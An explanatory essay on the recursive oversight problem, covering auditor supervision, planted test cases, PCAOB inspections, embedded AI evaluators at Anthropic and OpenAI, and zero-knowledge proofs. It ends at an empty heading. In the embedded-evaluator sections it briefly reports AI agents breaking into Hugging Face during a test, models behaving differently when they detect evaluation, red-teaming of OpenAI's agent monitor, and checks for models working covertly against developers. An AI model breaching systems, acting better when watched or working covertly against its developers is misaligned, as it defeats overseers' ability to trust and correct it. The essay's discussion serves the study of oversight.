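# The recursive oversight problem: who audits the auditors when the data stay hidden

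## Why checking a system can create another party that needs checking

The recursive oversight problem arises when someone checks how an organisation uses sensitive data or runs an AI system. The checker often has to see the sensitive material, could then misuse it, and so needs checking too. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows*, a lesson from a community that builds open-source privacy software, explains this with a student who uses medical records for research. A supervisor watches the student in case the student misuses the records. But while the records are on the student's own computer, the student can pass them on, and the supervisor will probably never find out. Moving the records to the supervisor's computer lets the supervisor see everything the student does, but the supervisor could then misuse them. The university could watch the supervisor, but it would then need watching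 too.

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues named the problem in a 2020 paper on "structured transparency", their term for allowing the agreed uses of information while preventing others. They argued that an overseer needs access to do the job, and that each grant of access adds a party who could abuse it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues later wrote in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) that oversight "creates another, even more knowledgeable entity that could potentially misuse that information". For example, a regulator that inspects forty lenders can end up knowing more about borrowers than any one of those lenders does. OpenMined calls this the recursive enforcement problem.

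The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but the supply of guards is finite. Having each guard watch several others helps only until the capacity for guarding runs out. Hurwicz nonetheless judged the situation in practice "not so bad". Some rules need no human guard, such as the one in his example, where a car park device slashes the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit. Some people in authority also have both the honesty and the power to keep those below them in line.

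Hurwicz considered a rule successfully enforced when breaking it is less attractive than following it. That condition is unusually hard to meet with data. A supervisor who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the copying is harder to notice than the theft of a painting. Because the supervisor is unlikely to be caught, the threat of punishment deters much less. Political systems deal with untrustworthy authorities by dividing power among them, but OpenMined points out that this is harder with data, because a record that several people are supposed to control still has to be stored on one machine.

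### The copy, bundling and edit problems

People appoint overseers for data because sharing information goes wrong in some predictable ways. The most basic is the copy problem, in which the sender can no longer control what happens to information once someone else has a copy. *Structured Transparency* (Trask, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can currently solve this problem and that it gets worse quickly as a collaboration grows. If each of *n* parties shares data with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) sharing relationships, so adding an auditor to two parties on the same terms raises the number from two to six.

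The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means sharing others that nobody needed to share. A bartender checking whether a customer is over 18 also sees the customer's name, address and exact date of birth. A card that just read "over 18" would reveal less, but the bartender couldn't tell whether it was genuine. The problem is worst in audits because checking a fact tends to require the surrounding detail.

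The edit problem is that whoever stores a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Bluemke and colleagues apply this to AI, where a company that receives an approved model may want evidence that it is the same model the auditor examined, with no later changes by the developer.

A trusted third party helps with all of these problems. It can investigate and punish people who misuse their copies, examine the whole bundle and tell others only the conclusion, and compare a company's reports with the original records. But it does all this by looking at the data, so it ends up with a copy, usually of the whole bundle.

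### What an ordinary audit of a lender exposes

Suppose a lender has made 100,000 loan decisions, 50,000 for each of two groups of applicants. It approved 31,000 applicants in the first group (62%) and 27,500 in the second (55%). A rule limits the gap between the two approval rates to 5 percentage points. The lender's gap is 7 points, so it has broken the rule. The lender is the data holder, the party whose records are being examined. The auditor tests a claim about those records and reports the result.

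The answer depends on only four numbers, the size of each group and the number of approvals in each. But an auditor who accepted those numbers from the lender without checking them could miss falsified records. If the lender changed 1,000 refusals in the second group to approvals, one record in every hundred overall, the second group's approval rate would rise to 57%, the gap would be exactly 5 points, and the lender would pass.

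So the auditor asks for the list of decisions, with each applicant's group and outcome. The list could contain false entries too. To test it, the auditor needs the application files, with names, incomes, account numbers and credit histories, and probably the lender's payment records, to see whether the people listed as approved received any money. If the auditor also wants to know why the gap exists, the lender has to open up its scoring model. OpenMined notes that companies have credible reasons to resist that last request, because the model may be valuable intellectual property and people who know how it works may find it easy to fool.

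In practice the auditor would read only a sample of the 100,000 files. This reduces how many people's details the auditor reads but does much less to limit access, because a sample is only useful if the auditor can choose any file and the lender cannot predict which. The auditor reports only that the gap is over the limit, but is left with access to the finances of 100,000 people and a record of which group each belongs to.

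### Can the auditor misuse the data, and can anyone rely on the verdict?

"Who audits the auditors?" combines two questions: whether the overseer can misuse what it sees, and whether outsiders can rely on what it reports. Either failure can happen without the other, since an auditor could keep every file secure but publish a false verdict, or reach a sound verdict but sell the files.

One documented case of misuse by an overseer is close to the lender example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US agency whose examiners collect confidential information from the financial firms they supervise. Orrick's *OIG makes seven recommendations for CFPB following major incident* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that one examiner sent about 65 emails containing such information to a personal account between February 2022 and February 2023. The breach affected about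 256,000 consumers and 46 institutions, according to the Federal Reserve OIG (2025), the inspector general's office that oversees both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB. The employee was authorised to open the files, as The Record's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says former employee sent confidential info* reported.

What followed looks much like OpenMined's chain of student, supervisor and university. The bureau watches the lenders, and the inspector general now examined the bureau. *The CFPB Can Improve Its Safeguards for Protecting Confidential Supervisory Information* (2025) found that the bureau's guidance did not effectively limit which files examiners could open. The bureau outlined action on six of the seven recommendations but gave no dates. Orrick's *OIG reports declining cybersecurity maturity ratings at the Fed and the CFPB* (2026) says that a year later the inspector general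 rated the security programmes of both the bureau and the Federal Reserve "no longer effective", with the bureau's programme down two levels. American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* adds that the inspector general's office found users at the Federal Reserve with more access to sensitive information than their examination assignments appeared to warrant. The second layer of oversight found real faults, but only after the data had left the bureau, and the faults were not fixed quickly.

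An overseer can also misuse data without leaking them. Georgetown Law's (2024) proposals for regulating technology companies call for safeguards to keep information that agencies collect out of unrelated criminal, immigration and national security investigations. In the lender's case, if a fairness auditor handed loan files to an immigration authority, the files would stay within government, but many applicants would still regard that as a betrayal. Authorised access is therefore itself a way for data to escape, though none of this shows how often misuse happens, and most examiners presumably never misuse data.

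An auditor that relies on the company it audits may need checking too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of third-party audits of algorithms, points to clear precedents in other fields for auditors compromised because the audited company selects, pays or employs them. Adding more auditors does not automatically help. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors, some of them dishonest, who jointly measure a gap between two groups. It warns that if one party adds up everyone's figures, an attacker who compromises that party could dictate the result.

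Hiding the data from the auditor makes the first question easier and the second harder. An auditor who never receives the loan files cannot email them to a personal account. But people judge whether information is genuine partly by noticing details that don't fit, which OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* calls checking internal consistency. An auditor reading the lender's files might notice 1,000 "approved" applicants who never received a loan, but an auditor who receives only the figure "5 points" could not. Anyone who relies on the second auditor's verdict also relies on the software that produced the figure and on whoever supplied the data.

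### Five functions, and the claim that they break the circle

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues split the control of information into five functions, which they explain by comparison with sending a letter. The table shows their comparison alongside the lender's audit.

| Function | In the letter | In the lender's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: processing information without being able to read it | The envelope | The test runs over 100,000 decisions that the auditor cannot open |
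| Output privacy: giving a result that nobody can work back from to the hidden information | Leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter | The reported gap does not reveal whether a particular applicant got a loan |
| Input verification: showing that information comes from the right source | The signature | Evidence that these are the lender's real decisions |
| Output verification: showing that the processing has the properties it should | The wax seal | Evidence that the 7-point figure came from the test both sides agreed on |
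| Flow governance: settling who may change the arrangement | A safe with a combination lock | Neither the lender nor the auditor can replace the test alone |

The comparison works well for the envelope and the signature. It fits output verification less closely, because a wax seal only shows that nobody has tampered with the letter, whereas an audit needs evidence that someone did a calculation correctly. OpenMined uses the term more broadly, to include checking that a hidden algorithm is accurate or fair. In the lender's case these are different checks, since the auditor wants to know that the test ran properly and the public wants to know that the lender treats both groups acceptably.

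Flow governance is easy to overlook because it concerns the rules of the audit rather than the data. If the lender could quietly switch to a test that left out the least favourable branch offices, the other four functions could all work as intended and the audit would still cover the wrong set of branches.

Bluemke and colleagues' central claim is that two of the five, output verification and input privacy, can together "overcome" the recursive oversight problem. The regress starts because each overseer needs its own copy of the data. Suppose instead that the lender keeps the data and agrees with the auditor on a test plan that specifies the exact questions, the code and the permitted outputs. In this privacy-preserving audit, the auditor sees no records, but receives the result and evidence that the test ran as agreed. The auditor learns that the gap is 7 points and has no loan files to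 misuse, so no further overseer is needed to guard the auditor's copy. Bluemke and colleagues also draw the political conclusion that small organisations could audit information that nobody would ever hand over to them.

This is persuasive as an argument about misuse, provided the technology works as intended and the answers themselves reveal little. It is less clear how far the argument goes, and its proponents describe it inconsistently. Bluemke and colleagues also speak more modestly of "reducing" the problem. OpenMined credits a different function, flow governance. It calls data under shared control a "genuine solution" to the recursive enforcement problem, then says in the next sentence that shared control "alleviates" it. The argument was also more theoretical than practical when Bluemke and colleagues made it in 2023, since by their own account the field still lacked the general-purpose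 software needed for widespread use.

The larger gap affects those who rely on the result. Input privacy and output verification together can show them that the agreed test ran correctly on some hidden file, but not that the file is accurate. If the lender has already changed 1,000 refusals to approvals in that file, the test will still run correctly and return 5 points, and the lender will pass with its applicants' privacy intact. Catching the changes requires input verification, so someone or something has to vouch for the inputs.

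There are broadly four ways to respond. The first is to let auditors see everything and supervise them well. OpenMined's example is the secret Coca-Cola recipe, which a government official still had to certify as safe. The second is to replace the auditor's direct access with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement about hidden data and reveals nothing more, or with an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The third is to divide control, for instance by secret sharing, which splits data into pieces so that only a set number of holders acting together can recover the data. The fourth is to accept that some trust is always needed and to ask who or what must now be trusted. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes zero-knowledge audits of AI systems, concedes that the method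 "relocates" the need for trust. Regulators no longer have to believe the company, but they must believe that the cryptography is sound and that the proof is tied to the system the company actually runs.

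## The case for letting auditors see the data and supervising the auditors

An auditor who can read everything does not have to know beforehand what to look for. The lender's agreed test plan covers only the gap between two approval rates, which a privacy-preserving audit could measure. Suppose instead that the auditor works in the lender's offices with access to all the files. She notices that one branch refuses almost nobody in the second group, an apparently good sign. She then checks the branch's appointment diary and learns that staff have been telling people from that group not to bother applying. Those people are missing from the 100,000 decisions because they never applied, so no test of the decisions could have found them.

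She found this by following an oddity from one kind of record into another, and nobody could have written that search into a test plan without already suspecting the answer. She also has to use judgement, since an employee who says "you'd be wasting your time" might be discriminating or giving honest advice to someone with no income. Supporters of direct access accept that such an auditor learns a great deal, and propose to supervise her for that reason.

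People who audit AI systems make the same argument with a recent example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers everywhere it uses the model.

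Apollo was seeking this kind of access for itself, so it is not neutral, but some evidence supports its position. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving agents inside the company. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. They could not have run this exercise with access only to a public chatbot.

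### How much access an AI auditor needs

In early 2024, most outside audits of leading AI systems consisted of sending questions to a model and reading the answers, which is known as black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* for two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model itself, including the numbers it learned in training and its internal calculations. They can then attack the model more forcefully, try to interpret how it reaches its answers, and train it further to check for dangerous abilities masked by its usual refusals. "Outside-the-box" access gives auditors related material, such as the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results, which helps them decide where to look.

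Casper and colleagues proposed that companies limit the risk of leaks with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises. They also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result means little unless readers know how closely the auditor could look.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when auditors need more. Black-box testing gives evidence about the particular system being audited, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which now looks too strong. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work with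 OpenAI has shown that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a black-box auditor may see only the better behaviour.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for direct access. It recommends that third parties verify AI companies' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, under secure conditions. It also defines four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If two companies both call themselves audited, the levels would help readers distinguish the one that let a team test a model for a week from the one that let a team work inside for a year. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, another nonprofit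 evaluator, helped write the paper, so some of the people recommending deeper access work for organisations that would receive it.

### How a chain of overseers can end

None of this removes the regress of overseers. Besides tyre-slashing and the honest official, Hurwicz described several ways to end such a chain while everyone in it can still see what they are guarding.

One way to end the chain of oversight is to have the public supervise the top level. Suppose the officials who enforce a law are corrupt, and so are their supervisors. If the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them, and their successors will have a selfish reason to keep the officials honest. No one else needs to oversee the voters, because the officials already enforce the law against them as citizens.

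A chain of guards can also form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough if being watched keeps each of them honest. The weakness is collusion. Guard 1 has some power over guard 3, who supervises guard 1's own checker, so all three have a reason to go easy on one another.

Hurwicz's other example doesn't depend on anyone being honest. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected senior judicial officials then set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The sting helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe they acted out of self-interest.

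These ways of ending the chain of oversight all depend on somebody finding out about failures. Voters, for example, cannot punish a supervisor for a failure they never hear about. If the public is to be the final check on an audit, what the auditor may publish matters as much as its access to the data.

### Planted violations and what they can test

A supervisor can also create the evidence. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposed a contract that makes a monitor do the work even when nobody else can see whether he is paying attention. An earlier draft (Rahman, 2010) uses the example of a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to check the till against the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money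 from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

Secretly testing inspectors and officers is already common practice. The US Transportation Security Administration tests baggage inspectors by adding images of bombs to their X-ray screens. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they handed in the full amount.

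Rahman works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. With probability *μ*, the owner tells Friday to work, and otherwise secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson earns 1/*μ* dollars for reporting work when Friday was told to work, and 1/(1 − *μ*) dollars for reporting shirking when Friday was told to shirk. Robinson earns nothing for a wrong report. If *μ* is 0.95, the two payments are about $1.05 and $20.

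Suppose checking takes Robinson $1 worth of effort. If he checks, he is always right and expects 0.95 × $1.05 + 0.05 × $20 = $2, or $1 after subtracting his effort. If he never checks, he also expects $1, whether he always reports that Friday worked (0.95 × $1.05) or always reports that Friday shirked (0.05 × $20). Robinson therefore loses nothing by checking, and raising both payments slightly makes checking the better choice. But the owner can't save money by making the tests very rare, because the reward for catching a violation has to rise as violations become scarcer. With a test 1% of the time, the reward is $100.

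Rahman also explains why the monitor's shortcuts don't start a new regress. A contract of this kind can discourage shortcuts that change the pattern of the monitor's reports. A shortcut that makes no detectable difference does no harm, because the monitor still catches the worker as reliably as under the proper procedure. The monitor might then look for a shortcut within that shortcut, and so on, but Rahman shows that if everyone has a finite number of options, the monitor eventually reaches a way of behaving from which no undetectable change would benefit the monitor.

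Suppose the supervisor of the lender's auditor randomly mixes invented loan files containing obvious violations into the real ones, so that each file has a 5% chance of being a plant. An auditor who approves everything unread has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of being exposed within 60 files, of which about three, on average, would be plants. An auditor who reads a random half of the 60 files has a 78% chance of missing at least one plant. If only 1% of files are plants, the auditor who reads nothing has a 45% chance of exposure over 60 files, and the supervisor needs about 300 files to reach 95%.

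This helps with the recursive oversight problem because the supervisor needs to know which files are planted but does not have to read any real borrower's file. Each overseer in the chain can therefore know less than the one below. The supervisor must still know what a real file looks like, or the auditor will spot the fakes.

The test measures only whether the auditor looks for the kinds of violation the supervisor thought to plant. Opening the appointment diary would not have improved the auditor's result. The test also does not show whether she copies files. A supervisor could plant a fictitious borrower to trace a leak, but would detect one only if that borrower's details turned up elsewhere.

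Planted cases also work badly against collusion, as Rahman acknowledges. Friday could tell Robinson what orders he had received, and then neither would need to work. Rahman replies that they might still keep quiet, since the contract gives them no positive reason to talk. That is not very reassuring when the lender has something to hide. The lender knows which files are its own, so it could give the auditor a list of the plants, and she could flag those and pass everything else.

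Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumes that guardians have no ethical motives, that each monitors another along a chain, and that any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. If they are limited, his answer to who guards the guardians is "no one". Hurwicz is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks that a few people in authority are honest and that others gain by exposing corruption. So a chain of overseers can work without hiding the data, but it needs someone whose neighbours cannot corrupt them.

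### How the United States supervises financial auditors

Financial auditing in the US has such a chain. A listed company picks and pays the accounting firm that audits it, and the firm sees its confidential records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then inspects the firm. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the board must inspect firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It must also publish a report on each inspection, which the law requires of no other US regulator with inspection powers.

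Inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits, chosen largely by risk and partly at random. They record a "Part I.A deficiency" when a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be correct, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The latest results came out on 13 August 2026, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

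| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across all the firms it inspected. These figures probably overstate the failure rate among audits in general, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, but they still support the case for supervising auditors. The largest firms signed opinions they could not support despite having full access and professional training, and it took inspectors with access to the working papers to discover this.

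The steep fall in 2025 may be good news. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, sees meaningful progress in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) statement, but cautions that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm.

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB and wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, doubts that better auditing explains all of the drop in the Big Four's combined rate from 20% to 8%. He calculates that the trend since 2022 would have brought the rate down only to 17%, and he puts the odds that chance produced the drop at 1 in 14,000. The drop could still reflect a change in how inspectors choose audits or how strictly they judge them.

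Kramer's suspicion concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Under the current administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, slashed the board's budget and made it reduce its staff. Firms see their inspection reports in draft and have 30 days to challenge the findings before the board, after which they can ask the SEC to review any that remain. The Big Four's reports all carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, which Kramer thinks could mean that some firms got findings removed. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, the firm with the sharpest improvement. Kramer does not claim that they intervened, but he asks whether they stood aside. He admits that he is speculating, and the law keeps the whole process confidential.

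Enforcement has slowed as well. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July and five afterward. Of the year's $17.6 million in penalties, $17.3 million came before she left.

This chain runs from the accounting firm to the PCAOB, the SEC, Congress and finally the voters, which is roughly how Hurwicz thought a chain should end. The confidentiality rules leave the people at the end with little information. Kramer suggests that Congress could demand the draft reports, and that corporate audit committees could ask the accounting firms for them.

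### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began to build something similar in autumn 2026, but without the public inspectorate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

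Anthropic's arrangement with METR came much closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

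METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, but it has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

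OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December on OpenAI's own safety tests. The visits are short, but evaluators could set up hidden tests that recur after they leave.

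Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that serious risks arise before release, so this restriction withholds from the public much of what embedded evaluators are meant to find.

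Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak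 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

An agreed test plan would miss the kind of lead that starts with a nervous employee. If that employee has to go through the company before talking to the auditors, the auditors lose much of the advantage of being in the building.

All of this remains voluntary. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of keeping that pledge (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). How such evaluators are funded, how much access they get and whom they report to were still open questions, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into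 the spotlight* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with financial auditing.

| Auditor | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor or its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm at a listed company | The company | The company | The PCAOB, under the SEC |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic has discussed self-funded pilots with nonprofits | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can dispute them publicly |
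| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting terms were still under discussion in October |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, apart from computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions; an OpenAI Foundation board committee hears disputes |
| External auditors under the accord | Each company | Left open | Left open |

In every row of the table, the organisation under audit picks its auditor. Financial auditing differs in the last column because a public body inspects the accounting firms and publishes its findings. State law could provide similar supervision for AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern AI audits, and the California measure provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can let a state remove an auditor who covers up for a client, but it does not by itself determine who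 chooses or pays the auditor.

### Leaks and capture

Each additional person with access to the data might leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each inspector has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year and that inspectors act independently. With ten inspectors, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With fifty, it is about 40%. The chance of catching a lazy auditor grows quickly in the same way, but here the growth harms the data holder.

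AI companies take the risk of leaks seriously because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once and having their own employees observe the evaluators at work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they leave the company under audit as the final supervisor of its own auditors.

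Precautions against leaks can also discourage people from talking to auditors. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

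Capture is harder to measure than leaking because it need not involve any wrongdoing. Accenture can do honest work on Anthropic's safety while hoping to keep its other business with Anthropic. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like ordinary contract work. A company that picks all its inspectors can influence all of them by not inviting back the ones who find too much.

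## The case for mathematical proof in place of access

Letting people inside the company creates risks of leaks and capture. Both risks would be smaller if the lender instead sent the auditor a computer file proving that its two approval rates are no more than 5 points apart. Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s how to prove a fact about hidden information without revealing anything else. The lender must first fix its records in place, so that it cannot later swap them for more flattering ones.

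### Fixing the records without showing them

The tool for this is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, usually of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. If the lender publishes the hash of its records today and shows someone the records next year, that person can hash them again and see whether the strings match.

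A published value like this is a commitment. It must be binding, meaning the lender cannot later produce different records that fit it, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn the records from it. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding. If a record contains only an applicant's number, group and outcome, there are just four possible versions of it, and anyone could hash all four to see which one matches. So the lender adds a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it.

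If the lender hashed all 100,000 records as one file, it could not show a single record without showing the rest. A hash tree avoids this. The lender hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. Since each step halves the number of hashes and 2^17 is 131,072, 17 steps are enough for 100,000 records. The lender publishes only the 32-byte root.

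To show that the tree contains a particular record, the lender hands over the record, its salt and about 17 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The person checking combines them step by step and compares the result with the published root. An applicant could use this to confirm that the lender had committed to a record of her refusal, without learning anything about anyone else. If the lender changed 1,000 refusals to approvals after publishing the root, the records would no longer match it. But a commitment does not show whether records are true, so this check would not detect changes made before the root was published.

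### Proving a total without showing the numbers in it

A zero-knowledge proof has three defining properties, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out for audits of language models. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true.

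A small example shows how to have all three at once. Suppose the lender has five records, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. It wants to prove that they add up to 3. It commits to each number with a scheme that lets anyone add two sealed numbers without opening either. Both sides keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 279 becomes 79.

The lender picks a random number from 0 to 99 to mask each record, say 37, 82, 5, 64 and 91. It commits to these masks and announces that the last two digits of their sum are 79. The auditor then flips a coin.

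- If the coin lands heads, the lender opens the five masks, and the auditor checks that they add up to 79.
- If it lands tails, the lender opens the sum of each record and its mask: 38, 82, 6, 65 and 91. The auditor checks that these add up to 82, which is 79 plus the claimed 3.

Either way, the auditor sees five random numbers. The 38 could be an approval with a mask of 37 or a refusal with a mask of 38. The auditor never sees both the masks and the masked records in the same round, and the lender picks new masks for each round.

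Now suppose the lender falsely claims four approvals. If it announces the true total of 79 for the masks, the auditor will catch the lie on tails, because the masked records add up to 82 and the auditor expects 83. If it announces 78, it will pass on tails, but the auditor will catch it on heads. The lender has to guess the result before the flip, so it gets away with the lie half the time. Its chance of passing every round is one in four over two rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 over 20.

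The auditor learns nothing about individual records from these rounds because he could have invented the rounds himself, by deciding how the coin would land and then writing down random numbers with the right total. The real rounds convince him because the lender committed to its numbers before he flipped the coin.

Someone who reads only the transcript cannot tell whether the auditor and the lender made it up together. The usual solution, named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, replaces the coin with a hash of the lender's own commitments. The lender cannot choose the hash's value, and anyone can recompute it later. But the lender can now retry in private with new masks until the hash comes out in its favor. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a lender making a million attempts a second would need about a second.

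Practical systems therefore need a far smaller chance of error, without thousands of coin flips. They turn the whole calculation into a polynomial, an expression like 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, and test it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. *Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), draws its random points from about 2^124 possibilities, so a false polynomial of degree one million has at most about a 1 in 2^104 chance of passing a single test.

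### Writing the 5-point rule as arithmetic

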